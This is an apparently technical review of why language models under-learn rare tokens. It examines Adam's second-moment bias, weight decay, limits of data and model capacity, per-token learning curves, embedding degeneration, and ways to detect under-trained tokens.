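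Raising beta2 is a simpler remedy, but the longer memory can also slow training. Kim (2026), in *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam*, constructed problems in which frequent small gradients point in the right direction and a rare large one points the other way. The large gradient then keeps the divisor high for many steps, which shrinks the useful updates. The best memory length therefore depends on which gradients are informative, but a single value of beta2 applies to all parameters.

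### Tests with known frequencies

Kar's derivation relies on strong simplifications. It follows a single output bias, sets epsilon to zero, leaves out the averaging of past gradients, and has the token appear at perfectly regular intervals. Kar relaxed most of these assumptions in small experiments.

When a simulated token appeared at regular intervals, the exact version of the formula was accurate to within 1%. Adding Adam's usual averaging of gradients changed the result by at most 6%. When the token appeared at random instead, the results stayed fairly close to the formula for kappa below 1, but for kappa of 2 or more, the token's probability was typically hundreds of times lower than predicted.

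The formula is a reasonable guide to when the bias begins, but it badly underestimates the bias for the rarest tokens because long gaps lower the logit disproportionately. At a kappa of 5, a gap of twice the average length pushes the logit down about 13 times as far as an average gap does. If appearances are random, about one gap in seven is at least that long.

The clearest evidence that the bias comes from the optimizer is Kar's next experiment, which trained a model to learn only the overall frequencies of 5,000 tokens. The model started with exactly the right probabilities, so slow learning could not have caused any gap at the end. After 300,000 steps, Adam and RMSProp gave too little probability to tokens with a kappa above 1. Near a kappa of 5, RMSProp gave tokens about 3% of their correct probability, compared with the predicted 22%. Under SGD, AMSGrad and Coupled Adam, which uses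 the same divisor for every token, the probabilities of tokens with a kappa of at least 1 were typically off by only 4% or 5%.

In the last experiment, Kar trained a small neural network on 520,000 pairs of neighbouring tokens, in batches of 256 pairs. Kar generated the text from an artificial language of 2,048 tokens in which each token depends only on the one before. The table shows the results for tokens expected in fewer than one batch in 20. The last column gives the divergence between the language's true probabilities and the model's, averaged over contexts, so lower is better.

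| Optimizer | Average log ratio for rare tokens | Typical share of true frequency | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | −0.22 | 80% | 0.094 |
| Adam, beta2 = 0.95 | −2.72 | 7% | 0.228 |
| Adam, beta2 = 0.999 | −0.06 | 94% | 0.159 |
| AMSGrad, beta2 = 0.95 | −0.14 | 87% | 0.124 |
| Coupled Adam, beta2 = 0.95 | −0.18 | 84% | 0.124 |

SGD has no such bias, so its 20% shortfall probably reflects unfinished training, and differences of that size between optimizers are weak evidence of bias. Adam with a beta2 of 0.95 had a 93% shortfall, which almost disappeared when beta2 was raised. The missing probability went to common tokens, which got only about 4% more than they should have.

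Under-prediction of rare tokens can't explain the whole difference in fit, because Adam with a beta2 of 0.999 gave them almost the right average probability but still fitted the language worse than SGD, AMSGrad and Coupled Adam. Some of the divergence may also come from overfitting, or learning chance patterns in the training sample, because the network went through the same data about ten times.

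These experiments convincingly show under-prediction in small models. They do not show that Adam makes a model choose a common token when the context supports a rare one equally well, because Kar measured averages over all contexts. Kar also leaves open whether the effect is measurable in large language models.

### The shift of all output rows

Adam also moves the output rows of all tokens in a common direction, an effect that is easy to confuse with this one. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit does not change the probabilities. The gradients p − y also add up to zero across the vocabulary, because the probabilities and the targets each add up to 1. SGD therefore changes individual output rows but leaves their average unchanged.

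Under Adam, the updates no longer add up to zero because different rows have different divisors. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, found that a token's second-moment estimate is roughly proportional to its frequency. The divisor is the square root of that estimate, so a token 100 times rarer has a divisor about 10 times smaller. Adam therefore enlarges the updates for rare tokens relative to those for common ones, and the average row drifts.

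Coupled Adam prevents the drift by averaging the second-moment estimates over the whole vocabulary, so that every token has the same divisor. It also greatly reduces the under-prediction of rare tokens, because one token's appearance barely changes an average over thousands of tokens. But it removes the larger steps that help Adam learn rare tokens quickly.

In models with 125 to 760 million parameters, Coupled Adam lowered the test loss by 0.03 to 0.06 nats after 20 billion tokens. The results for larger models were mixed:

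| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss with Adam | Loss with Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 2.433 | 2.448 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 2.278 | 2.277 |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 2.257 | 2.273 |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 2.131 | 2.129 |

Coupled Adam did worse in the shorter runs and about equally well in the longer ones. This would make sense if rare tokens were learned more slowly but caught up, although Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk did not report the loss by token frequency. They trained each of the larger models only once, so the differences in the longer runs are too small to mean much.

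They also trained a 125-million-parameter model using SGD, with a carefully tuned learning rate, for the embeddings and Adam for the rest. The embeddings also served as output rows. Compared with training the whole model with Adam, the loss was higher after 5 billion tokens (3.17 against 3.14), the same after 10 billion and lower after 20 billion (3.00 against 3.03). So Adam's larger steps for rare embeddings seem to help early in training but may not be needed in a long run.

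Subtracting the average output row from every row after each step stops the drift more directly. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, show that this leaves all probabilities, the loss and the gradients unchanged, so centering can't correct the under-prediction of rare tokens.

Kar's small network also shows that lowering the average logit is separate from holding rare tokens below their frequency. AMSGrad lowered the average logit by about 5, yet rare tokens were no further below their frequency than with SGD. Coupled Adam did not change the average, and Adam with a beta2 of 0.95 lowered it by about 47.

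With exact arithmetic and the ordinary loss, the common shift can't affect predictions if the output rows are separate from the input embeddings and have no weight decay. It can matter in four situations:

- **Limited precision.** Computers round large numbers more coarsely. Stollenwerk and colleagues give an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The top token should have a probability of 14.2%, but rounding its logit to 128 reduces that to 9.1%.
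- **Shared embeddings.** If the output rows also serve as input embeddings, the shift changes the model's input.
- **Weight decay.** Decay depends on the size of the rows, so it treats shifted rows differently.
- **Additional loss terms.** Some developers add a penalty on large logits, which then responds to the shift.

Rounding errors can ruin a training run. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained small models for much longer than usual at a very high learning rate. Models whose output layer used 16-bit numbers throughout failed first. Those with the usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers failed later, and those with a 32-bit output layer remained stable. Using SGD with momentum for the output layer alone also prevented the failures, even with mixed precision. These failures affect the whole model, and the experiments give no evidence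 that they hurt rare tokens in particular.

### Weight decay and rare tokens

Weight decay could harm rare tokens, because they seldom provide a gradient to counteract it. Pinto and colleagues tested its effect on Apple's OpenELM (270 million and 3 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2 (0.5 billion and 1.5 billion). They trained the models with AdamW on IMDB film reviews for 10,000 steps, using decay settings from 0 to 2.

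As decay increased, the loss rose considerably on tokens that occurred only one to three times as targets. It hardly changed on those that occurred roughly 20,000 to 59,000 times. Pinto and colleagues also compared the ordinary average loss with a balanced loss, which gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight however often it occurs:

| Weight decay | Average loss | Balanced loss | Balanced accuracy |
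|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 98.80% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 98.78% |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 | 98.78% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 98.76% |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 98.71% |

The balanced loss more than doubled, while the average loss rose by a third. A developer who watched only the average would miss much of the effect. Rare tokens also took longer to learn, and stronger weight decay widened the gap.

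However, all these losses were measured on the training data. An accuracy above 98% means the models had practically memorized the reviews, since nobody can predict the next word of an unfamiliar review that reliably. One of the main purposes of weight decay is to limit memorization, and a model can easily memorize a token that occurs once or twice without learning how to use it. A model with a higher training loss on such tokens could therefore predict new text equally well or better.

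Two other papers support this concern, although their results do not separate rare tokens from common ones. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which tested ordinary language models as well as diffusion models, found that weight decay did not help billion-parameter models trained for a single pass through 96 billion tokens, but improved the final results of those trained for 96 passes through one billion tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that stronger decay greatly reduces overfitting to repeated data but raises the loss in single-pass training.

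Pinto and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that does not depend on unfinished training. In their simplified model, training can freely choose the final vector for every context, and the loss includes a penalty on the size of these vectors and the output rows. Learning a token reduces the average loss in proportion to its frequency, so for a rare enough token the benefit is smaller than the penalty. With the same penalty strength for both, the best solution ignores every token for which, approximately:

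number of occurrences ≤ (penalty strength × number of training positions)²

With a million positions and a penalty strength of 0.00001, the model would ignore tokens with up to 100 occurrences. Doubling the penalty strength would raise that limit to 400.

This argument applies only loosely to real language models. It requires vectors with at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, and real models have far fewer. AdamW also keeps decay out of the loss, so Adam's division enlarges the gradients of rare tokens but not the decay. Decay can therefore hold those tokens back less than the theory implies.

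The decay settings are also hard to compare with those used in pretraining, because total shrinkage depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. In the runs of Pinto and colleagues, a setting of 0.1 would shrink a parameter with no gradient by only about 2.5%. The open model OLMoE used the same setting while training on 5.13 trillion tokens. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) found that this shrank some of OLMoE's input embeddings by a factor of more than 200 billion. So the small effect of 0.1 on film reviews doesn't mean it is harmless in pretraining.

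But none of the 251 tokens with vanished embeddings occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens, and every token that did occur had an embedding of ordinary length. Even occasional gradients seem to be enough to stop an input embedding from vanishing, though its length is a poor measure of how well the model has learned the token. Output rows are less likely to vanish because all text gives them some gradient.

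No one appears to have directly replicated Pinto and colleagues' experiment, and its loss measurements do not show whether rare tokens got less probability than their frequency. In a direct comparison on Kar's small network, with a beta2 of 0.95, adding weight decay of 0.1 raised the typical share for rare tokens from 7% to 11% and reduced the divergence from 0.228 to 0.183 nats. Decay in that run was strong enough to shrink a weight with no gradient by a factor of about 400. It may have helped because shrinking the output rows brings all logits closer together, which moves probability from common tokens to rare ones. Decay could therefore raise a rare token's average probability while making the model worse at recognizing where that token belongs.

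## The case that rare tokens lag because examples and model capacity are limited

Rare tokens may lag even if nothing distorts how a model learns them. A model has few examples of each rare token to learn from, and a model of limited size lowers its average loss most by using its parameters for common patterns.

Training on more text should help if rare tokens lag because the model has seen too few examples of them, and a larger model should help if they lag because capacity is limited.

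### How little evidence a rare token provides

If a token occurs n times in the training text, and the occurrences are independent, the relative uncertainty in its estimated frequency is about 1/√n. That is 1% for a token with 10,000 occurrences and 50% for a token with four. Learning which contexts the token tends to appear in takes many more examples than learning how common it is.

Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that if a token appears once in training, its embedding accumulates at most about 1/100,000 as much gradient signal as the embedding of a token that appears about a million times. The estimate follows mostly from the counts, with an allowance for differences in gradient size.

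A token can also be rare in one body of text and common in another. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes a billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of CommonCrawl, a large collection of web pages. The token for a full stop followed by a blank line is rare there, and the model had a high loss on it in test texts. Poor learning may be only part of the reason, because a model that has correctly learned that a token is rare in its training text will give it too little probability in texts where it is common.

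### When the loss on a single token falls

The best evidence on timing comes from *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. The S-shaped curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to each token occurrence has this formula:

loss at step t = final loss + drop × (1 − σ(sharpness × (t − learning time)))

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when z is 0. So if the loss falls from 5 nats to 3, the learning time is the step at which the fitted curve passes 4 nats.

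Learning time fell as token frequency rose, and it was also reproducible. Wang and colleagues plotted curves for example tokens across three runs with different random seeds. Each token's curves were very similar across the runs, with the drop at nearly the same point.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) had earlier found much the same in smaller models. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, they trained five GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters each and tracked the loss on a million token occurrences from unseen text. Frequent tokens were learned earlier and reached a lower final loss. For a typical occurrence, the loss curve from one run was closer to the same occurrence's curve from another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other occurrences, even though each run shuffled the training text differently.

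That consistency complicates the idea that a model learns a token once it has seen enough examples. Chang and colleagues argue that a model can learn some things only after acquiring other abilities. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens their models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. By about step 1,000, the predictions most resembled overall token frequencies. They then came closest to the statistics of two-token sequences, followed by sequences of three, four and five. A rare token that depends on a long context may therefore be learned late both because it has few examples and because the model must first learn to use shorter contexts, as the derivation of Yao and colleagues also implied.

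Chang and colleagues also measured forgetting, by adding up every rise in the smoothed loss curve for each occurrence of a token. Rare tokens were forgotten more, but frequency explained only 8.3% of the variation in forgetting. The token's probability given the previous four tokens explained another 14.9%, with unexpected tokens forgotten more. Some of this "forgetting" may be an improvement, since a model that gets better at predicting what follows a context can rightly lower the probability of an unusual continuation.

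Measures of learning time can be wrong when a model barely learns to predict a token. Chang and colleagues defined the age of acquisition as the step at which the loss is halfway between random guessing and its lowest point. By this measure, 122 occurrences with very unlikely continuations seemed to be among the earliest learned, but the loss for nearly all of them never improved on random guessing by more than 5%. Their loss dipped slightly at the start and then rose, so the measure wrongly counted them as learned early.

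### How abrupt drops produce a smooth average

The average loss of a language model falls smoothly, roughly as a power of the amount of training. This can happen even if the loss on each token falls abruptly, as long as the times at which tokens are learned are spread out in the right way.

Suppose every token occurrence in a test set loses 1 nat at its learning time, and the share not yet learned halves whenever training becomes four times as long:

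| Step | Share not yet learned | Average loss above the final level |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 0.4 nats |
| 40,000 | 20% | 0.2 nats |
| 160,000 | 10% | 0.1 nats |
| 640,000 | 5% | 0.05 nats |

The average follows a power law with an exponent of −1/2, although no single token does. In a test set of a million occurrences, about 200,000 separate drops happen between steps 10,000 and 40,000, and together they produce a smooth decline in the average.

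Wang and colleagues tested whether this describes real training. They gave every token's drop in loss the same average shape, so that tokens differed only in when they were learned. From the distribution of learning times, they then calculated how fast the average loss should fall. The result closely matched the measured speed in their 1.5-billion-parameter model. It also matched across models trained on different amounts of data (50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model, on 1 to 35 billion tokens) and across models of different sizes (60 runs on 10 billion tokens each, with about 400 million to 6 billion parameters).

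Part of this agreement is automatic, because the average of well-fitted curves has to resemble the average loss. The substantive finding is that the drops have nearly the same shape early and late, so tokens differ mainly in when they are learned. It is less clear why the learning times follow a power law. Wang and colleagues suggest that language has many specific patterns that are each rarely used, and fewer general ones that recur constantly. This fits Zipf's law, but they don't test it directly on natural text.

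They did vary the distribution of difficulty in an artificial task, arithmetic with expressions of ten different lengths. When all lengths were equally common, the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. The model still learned short expressions first and long ones last, so something can be learned late without being rare.

### Why timing cannot identify the cause

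If a model needs 1,000 examples of a token to learn it, a token that appears once in every 1,000 takes a million tokens of text to learn, and one that appears once in every 10 million takes 10 billion. Learning time is then inversely proportional to frequency. But plain gradient descent gives the same relationship in the toy problem with one parameter per token, where every step uses the exact gradient and a shortage of examples can't be the cause. Late learning of rare tokens therefore fits both explanations equally well.

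Reproducibility across seeds doesn't separate these explanations either. It rules out random variation as the main cause, and Wang and colleagues also take it as a reason to doubt that the optimizer shapes the loss curve. But all of their step-by-step runs used Adam with the same settings, and an optimizer that slows the learning of rare tokens would do so in every run.

Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the same data with Adam and with SGD. Adam made progress on rare tokens, while SGD made almost none. The data must therefore have contained enough examples, and the model must have had enough capacity, for at least the progress made with Adam. Limited examples and capacity can explain only the lag that remains with a good optimizer.

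An experiment that changed the data but kept the optimizer fixed gives some support to the scarcity view. Wang and colleagues used a 290-million-parameter model to estimate learning times for a billion tokens of candidate text. They then ranked passages by the share of tokens that the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and restarted training at step 2,000 with more of the high-ranked passages and fewer of the low-ranked ones. The loss on ordinary test text fell 11% faster. With a second method, which kept updating the mixture during training, it fell about 12% faster.

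In the arithmetic task, the same kind of intervention made learning 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. The drops came earlier but were no larger, so the extra examples made the model learn sooner but not learn more. However, the experiments selected examples by learning time rather than frequency, so neither shows that adding rare tokens would speed up training.

The timing of examples seems to matter as well as their number. In another arithmetic test, Wang and colleagues gave random wrong answers to examples that the model had never learned. These examples made up 5% of the training data, but the test loss hardly changed over 10,000 steps. The model must have been learning almost nothing from the correct versions at that stage. If rare tokens in difficult contexts behave similarly, some of their few appearances are wasted because they come before the model can learn from them.

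### How a small model can leave out rare patterns

The capacity argument is strongest in Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They analyze a simple model that learns several tasks at once and has room for a limited number of features, or directions in the input that help with a task. The average loss falls most if it keeps the features with the highest utility:

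utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

In an invented example, a common task makes up 10% of the data and a rare one 1%. The strengths of each task's features are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The best features are then:

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.1 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.025 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.011 |
| 4 | Rare task, first | 0.01 |
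| 5 | Common task, fourth | 0.006 |

A model with room for three features should learn nothing about the rare task, even though it could easily learn that task if trained on it alone, because replacing the third common feature with the first rare one would raise the average loss. With room for a fourth feature, the model should learn the rare task's most important feature. More training doesn't change how the features rank, and in Huang and colleagues' simulations, training for up to ten times as long did not improve the loss.

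During training, the shortage appears as interference between tasks. When a batch contains the rare task, the small model learns a little about it, but updates for common tasks overwrite this before the next rare example arrives. A larger model has already fitted the common tasks well, so their gradients are weak and progress on the rare task can accumulate.

Huang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They added two artificial tasks, comparison and modular addition, to ordinary text and varied how often each appeared, down to about one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. At the same overall frequency, comparison examples delivered in bursts up to 100 batches apart led to a higher loss than examples spread evenly.

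They then measured how closely the gradients from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the comparison task. For a model with 20 million parameters, the cosine similarity varied widely around 0.10, which suggests frequent accidental collisions. For a billion-parameter model, it stayed close to zero.

This is good evidence that capacity limits the learning of rare patterns. Model size was the main thing that changed, so a flaw in the optimizer can't easily explain the result. Adam may still contribute to the effect of spacing, since long gaps also unbalance its updates. The result is weaker evidence about rare tokens than about rare tasks. Each token has its own input embedding, which other tokens don't directly overwrite, so interference should mainly affect what the shared layers learn about when to use a rare token.

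### Whether tokens compete for the same parameters

If common tokens really crowd out rare ones, improving the loss on some tokens should make it worse on others. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, call this zero-sum learning. They measure it from the change in loss on every token between two points in training:

interference = 1 − |sum of all changes| / sum of the sizes of all changes

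If the loss on one token falls by 3 nats and the loss on another rises by 1, the net change is 2 and the sizes of the two changes add up to 4, so the interference is 0.5. Interference is 0 when every token improves and 1 when gains and losses cancel completely.

In models with 14 to 472 million parameters, the average loss fell quickly at first, but its decline slowed sharply after roughly 5,000 steps of half a million tokens each. Around that point, interference rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. Since progress is proportional to 1 minus the interference, this rise alone made progress ten times slower. The individual changes also shrank, but only by a factor of 1.5.

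But high interference doesn't prove a lack of capacity. At the imaginary feast where guests drink tea and mead equally often, a model that already gives each a probability of 50% can't improve on one without getting worse on the other. Even a perfect predictor would face this conflict wherever text is ambiguous. Larger models had less interference after the slowdown, though, which does suggest that capacity matters. Mircea and colleagues found that these models had more parameters along which different tokens' gradients agreed.

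The optimizer also affected the pattern. In a 144-million-parameter model, the slowdown came at about step 1,600 with Muon and 5,700 with AdamW, although training with Muon later became unstable. Mircea and colleagues did not break down their results by token frequency, so it remains unknown whether these conflicts usually favor common tokens.

### A larger vocabulary helps common words and hurts rare ones

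Kim and Woojin Chung's vocabulary experiments do measure common and rare words separately. They changed only the vocabulary and kept the training text and transformer layers the same. The table gives losses in nats on unseen text for the 2,500 most frequent words and the 20,000 rarest. The model sizes exclude the embeddings and output rows.

| Model size and training data | Vocabulary | Frequent words | Rare words | Average loss |
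|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million, 10 billion tokens | 24,000 | 4.07 | 11.18 | 3.18 |
| 85 million, 10 billion tokens | 196,000 | 3.98 | 13.40 | 3.14 |
| 85 million, 30 billion tokens | 24,000 | 3.85 | 10.20 | 2.99 |
| 85 million, 30 billion tokens | 196,000 | 3.74 | 11.79 | 2.94 |
| 450 million, 10 billion tokens | 24,000 | 3.77 | 9.69 | 2.99 |
| 450 million, 10 billion tokens | 196,000 | 3.68 | 12.76 | 2.89 |

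In the smallest setting, the larger vocabulary made frequent words about 10% more probable and rare words about one-ninth as probable. The average loss still fell, because frequent words account for about three quarters of it. The larger vocabulary therefore improved predictions of frequent words at the expense of rare ones, which is not just a delay common to every model.

A shortage of examples seems to explain the damage better than competition for capacity does. The larger vocabulary increased the total parameter count from 122 million to roughly 390 million. Moving to a model with 450 million parameters in its layers widened the rare-word penalty from 2.2 nats to 3.1, while tripling the data narrowed it to 1.6. With a small vocabulary, a rare word is split into pieces that the model also sees in many other words. Once the word has its own token, the model must learn that token from the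 word's few appearances.

*LongTail-Swap* (2025), a test of how well models handle rare words, gives similar evidence. Models with smaller vocabularies scored better, and models that read single characters lost little accuracy on the grammar of rare words. The character models lost much more on a test of meaning, where knowing the pieces of a word is less useful.

Adam may also account for some of the penalty. Kim and Chung used a beta2 of 0.95 and batches of about 524,000 tokens. By Kar's formula, under-prediction becomes substantial for tokens that occur fewer than about 700 times in 7.5 billion tokens of training text, and a larger vocabulary contains many more such tokens. Training the same models with a beta2 of 0.999 would show how much of the penalty this effect explains.

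Capacity does matter when the total number of parameters is fixed. Kim and Chung also trained a narrower model with a 49,000-entry vocabulary, so that it had about as many parameters as the 24,000-entry model. Its average loss was 3.56 nats, compared with 3.18 for the 24,000-entry model, and its benchmark accuracy was 50.7%, compared with 54.7%. The extra tokens took up parameters that would have been more useful in the rest of the model.

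With its full width, the 49,000-entry model reached 55.4%. Kim and Chung attribute such gains to the words in the benchmarks. The same 2,500 frequent words make up 76% to 78% of the text in three common tests of science knowledge and everyday reasoning, and about 72% in a fourth. A model can therefore improve on these tests while getting worse at rare words. These percentages are only indirect evidence, because a question may depend on its one unusual word. Kim and Chung note that earlier research on machine translation found the opposite effect, with more uneven token frequencies leading to worse results. They suggest that mistakes on rare words lower translation scores more than they lower scores on these tests.

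### More data, more parameters and longer training

In the same table, tripling the data lowered the loss on rare words by 1.0 nats with the small vocabulary, and making the model about five times as large lowered it by 1.5. With the large vocabulary, more data lowered it by 1.6 nats and a larger model by only 0.6. The loss on frequent words fell less in all four cases, by 0.2 to 0.3 nats. Model capacity therefore seems to limit learning of rare words more than the number of examples does when those words consist of familiar pieces, while the reverse seems true when each word has its own token. The comparison is rough, since the two changes differ in size and the rarest words may not be the same in both datasets.

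Larger models show a different pattern. Kim and Chung compared the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo-2:

| Model family | Frequent words, 1 billion | Frequent words, 7 billion | Rare words, 1 billion | Rare words, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 3.01 | 2.55 | 4.99 | 4.93 |
| OLMo-2 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 4.27 | 4.19 |

At this size, adding parameters improved predictions of frequent words by 0.4 to 0.5 nats and of rare words by less than 0.1. But the rare words came from a general list of web words that each appeared at least 10,000 times in about a trillion words, so many are not especially rare. The small gain could mean that the models lack examples of these words, or that the words can't be predicted much better from their contexts. Huang and colleagues saw larger gains from size because a model could learn to predict the answers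 in their artificial tasks from very little context.

Longer training helps a token only if the model is still able to learn it. In Mircea and colleagues' runs, doubling the training time after the slowdown lowered the average loss by about 0.9% in the smallest model and 2.4% in the largest. *LongTail-Swap* suggests that a model of fixed size also forgets words it has seen only once as the training data grow. It reports that when the training text grew to 100 million words, the accuracy of a model with one token per word fell to chance on the meaning of such words.

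The effect of longer training also depends on whether the text is new. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) held the total amount of training on a source constant and replaced some of its unique text with repeats. For Wikipedia, using each text twice raised the loss on unseen articles only slightly, but heavier repetition raised it substantially. The effect varied between sources, and the study did not measure rare tokens separately. A lack of new text probably affects rare tokens most, because a word that appears in five sentences still has only five contexts after ten passes through the data.

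## Do traces of low frequency remain inside trained models?

If low frequency only delays learning, a model that has trained long enough should handle rare and common tokens alike. Researchers can look for remaining differences in a finished model's weights and in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

Even a perfect transformer would show traces of frequency in its output rows if it had no output biases, because those rows would have to make rare tokens less likely than common ones. A trace is evidence of a handicap only if the model also predicts a rare token worse than the token's contexts allow.

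### The narrow cone of embeddings

In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) studied a transformer that translated English into German and used one matrix for both its input embeddings and its output rows. They found that almost every pair of word vectors in this matrix had a positive cosine similarity, so the vectors all lay in a narrow cone. Vectors from Word2Vec, an older method for learning word embeddings, spread out in all directions.

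Gao and colleagues traced the cone to the gradient of the output rows. A rare token is almost never the target, so nearly all of its updates push its row away from the final vector h. These updates push the rows of different rare tokens away from nearly the same vectors, so the rows end up close together even if the tokens have unrelated meanings.

The extreme case is a token that never occurs. Lowering its logit reduces the loss in every context. If all the h vectors lie on one side of some plane through the origin, moving the token's row away from that side lowers its logit in every context. Gao and colleagues proved that the loss then has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the row gets longer. They also showed that layer normalization makes this arrangement of h vectors very likely.

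They proved that if a token occurs in few enough sentences, its best row lies close to the best row for an absent token. The proof holds all other parameters fixed and requires a loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which a penalty on large weights can provide.

The theory describes where training ends, so the cone should remain in a fully trained model and doesn't depend on common tokens being learned first. The cone is partly justified, because a token that almost never occurs should have a low logit in almost every context. The harm comes mainly from the shared matrix, since the model also uses the same crowded vectors to identify the word it is reading. Rare tokens may not be the only cause of the cone, because Adam also shifts all output rows in a common direction.

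Gao and colleagues added a penalty on the average cosine similarity between words. It improved translation by about one point on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. However, Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the cone can still form under certain conditions even with this penalty.

### Freezing and gating the rare embeddings

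In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) left the embeddings of rare tokens untrained to test whether those tokens cause the cone. They trained a six-layer transformer on WikiText-103 and divided its vocabulary into the most common 30% of tokens, the middle 50% and the rarest 20%. The table converts their results to losses in nats. The last column shows how evenly the embeddings spread across directions, where 1 is the most even.

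| Training of the rare embeddings | Common | Middle | Rare | Average | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.81 | 5.41 | 6.70 | 3.03 | 0.29 |
| Frozen at their random starting values | 2.80 | 5.45 | 8.01 | 3.03 | 0.74 |

Freezing the embeddings of rare tokens made the whole set of embeddings much more evenly spread and slightly improved predictions of common tokens, but it made predictions of rare tokens far worse. A more even spread therefore doesn't mean that a model has learned its rare tokens well.

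Yu and colleagues also froze the rare embeddings at the start of the run and released them at different steps. Whenever these embeddings started to train, they collapsed towards a shared direction, and the common embeddings followed. The collapse happened even when the rare embeddings missed the first steps, which counts against the early advantage as the cause.

The gradient for a rare token's row has three parts:

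- a pull towards contexts where the token is the target
- a push away from contexts where the target is a more common token
- a push away from contexts where the target is another rare token

Blocking only the third part lowered the loss on rare tokens to 6.47 nats but changed little else. Blocking only the second part lowered that loss by roughly another 2 nats and largely prevented the collapse, but the loss on the middle group rose from 5.41 to 5.48.

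Their remedy, adaptive gradient gating, weakens the second part instead of blocking it. If a token's average number of appearances per batch, measured over roughly one pass through the data, is below a threshold, the method multiplies the push by that average. Yu and colleagues set the threshold between 0.01 and 0.05, so the push on these tokens shrinks to less than a twentieth of its normal size. A weaker gate reduces the third part for the very rarest tokens.

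In a 24-layer model with the GPT-2 Medium design, gating lowered the loss on rare tokens from 6.08 to 4.32 nats and raised evenness from 0.38 to 0.81. The loss on the middle group hardly changed, and the loss on common tokens rose by only 0.004 nats. Common tokens are so numerous that this small rise offset the gain on rare tokens, and the average loss stayed the same to within rounding. If gating had only repaired poor learning of rare tokens, the average should have fallen slightly.

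A likely explanation is that gating makes the model predict rare tokens too often. In a model with only output biases, scaling the gradients that lower a token's probability to one twentieth would make its average probability settle at about 20 times its frequency. A full transformer can partly compensate in its other layers, which still receive the ordinary gradient. But the number of different rare tokens among the model's top predictions rose from 91 to 345, compared with 300 in the human text. Yu and colleagues did not compare average probabilities with frequencies, so we don't know how much of the gain came from over-prediction.

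They also checked how well the similarity between embeddings matched human ratings of word similarity. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in rank, gating raised the score from 34 to 55 on one general set of word pairs and from 35 to 65 on another. On a set built around rare words, the score rose only from 32 to 36. Gating apparently improved the embeddings of ordinary words more than those of rare ones. This is expected when rare words have few examples, because reducing harmful pushes can stop rare tokens from crowding together but adds no information about what they mean.

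### Tokens with almost no examples

Some vocabulary entries hardly occur in training. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, often from different text, and byte-pair encoding keeps the intermediate pieces it creates. For instance, the GPT-2 tokenizer has a token for "TheNitrome", a piece of the username "TheNitromeFan". Because the tokenizer merges the full name into one token, the shorter piece should rarely appear on its own. Such "glitch tokens" can make a model produce garbled text.

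Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find under-trained tokens from a model's weights:

1. Choose tokens that almost certainly never occurred in training, such as unused placeholders, and average their output rows.
2. Measure the cosine distance between this average and every other row. Absent tokens all get similar downward pushes, so their rows should share a direction.
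3. Take the closest 2% and ask the model to repeat each token, using prompts that make it repeat ordinary tokens with high probability. A token counts as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in all of them.

For models with separate input embeddings, Land and Bartolo instead rank tokens by the length of those embeddings. If a token never appears in training, its embedding either keeps its small starting length or shrinks through weight decay.

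They checked the method on OLMo v1.7, an open model with public training data. The weight measures correlated strongly with how often each token appeared, across the whole frequency range. Output rows have to reflect frequency anyway, so for most tokens this correlation isn't a sign of poor training. The repetition test gives better evidence of poor training, because a well-trained model should be able to repeat even a rare token when the prompt clearly calls for it. They tested all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained, the large majority of which were in the closest 2%.

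The counts varied widely among models released up to 2024:

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 14 | 0.03% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
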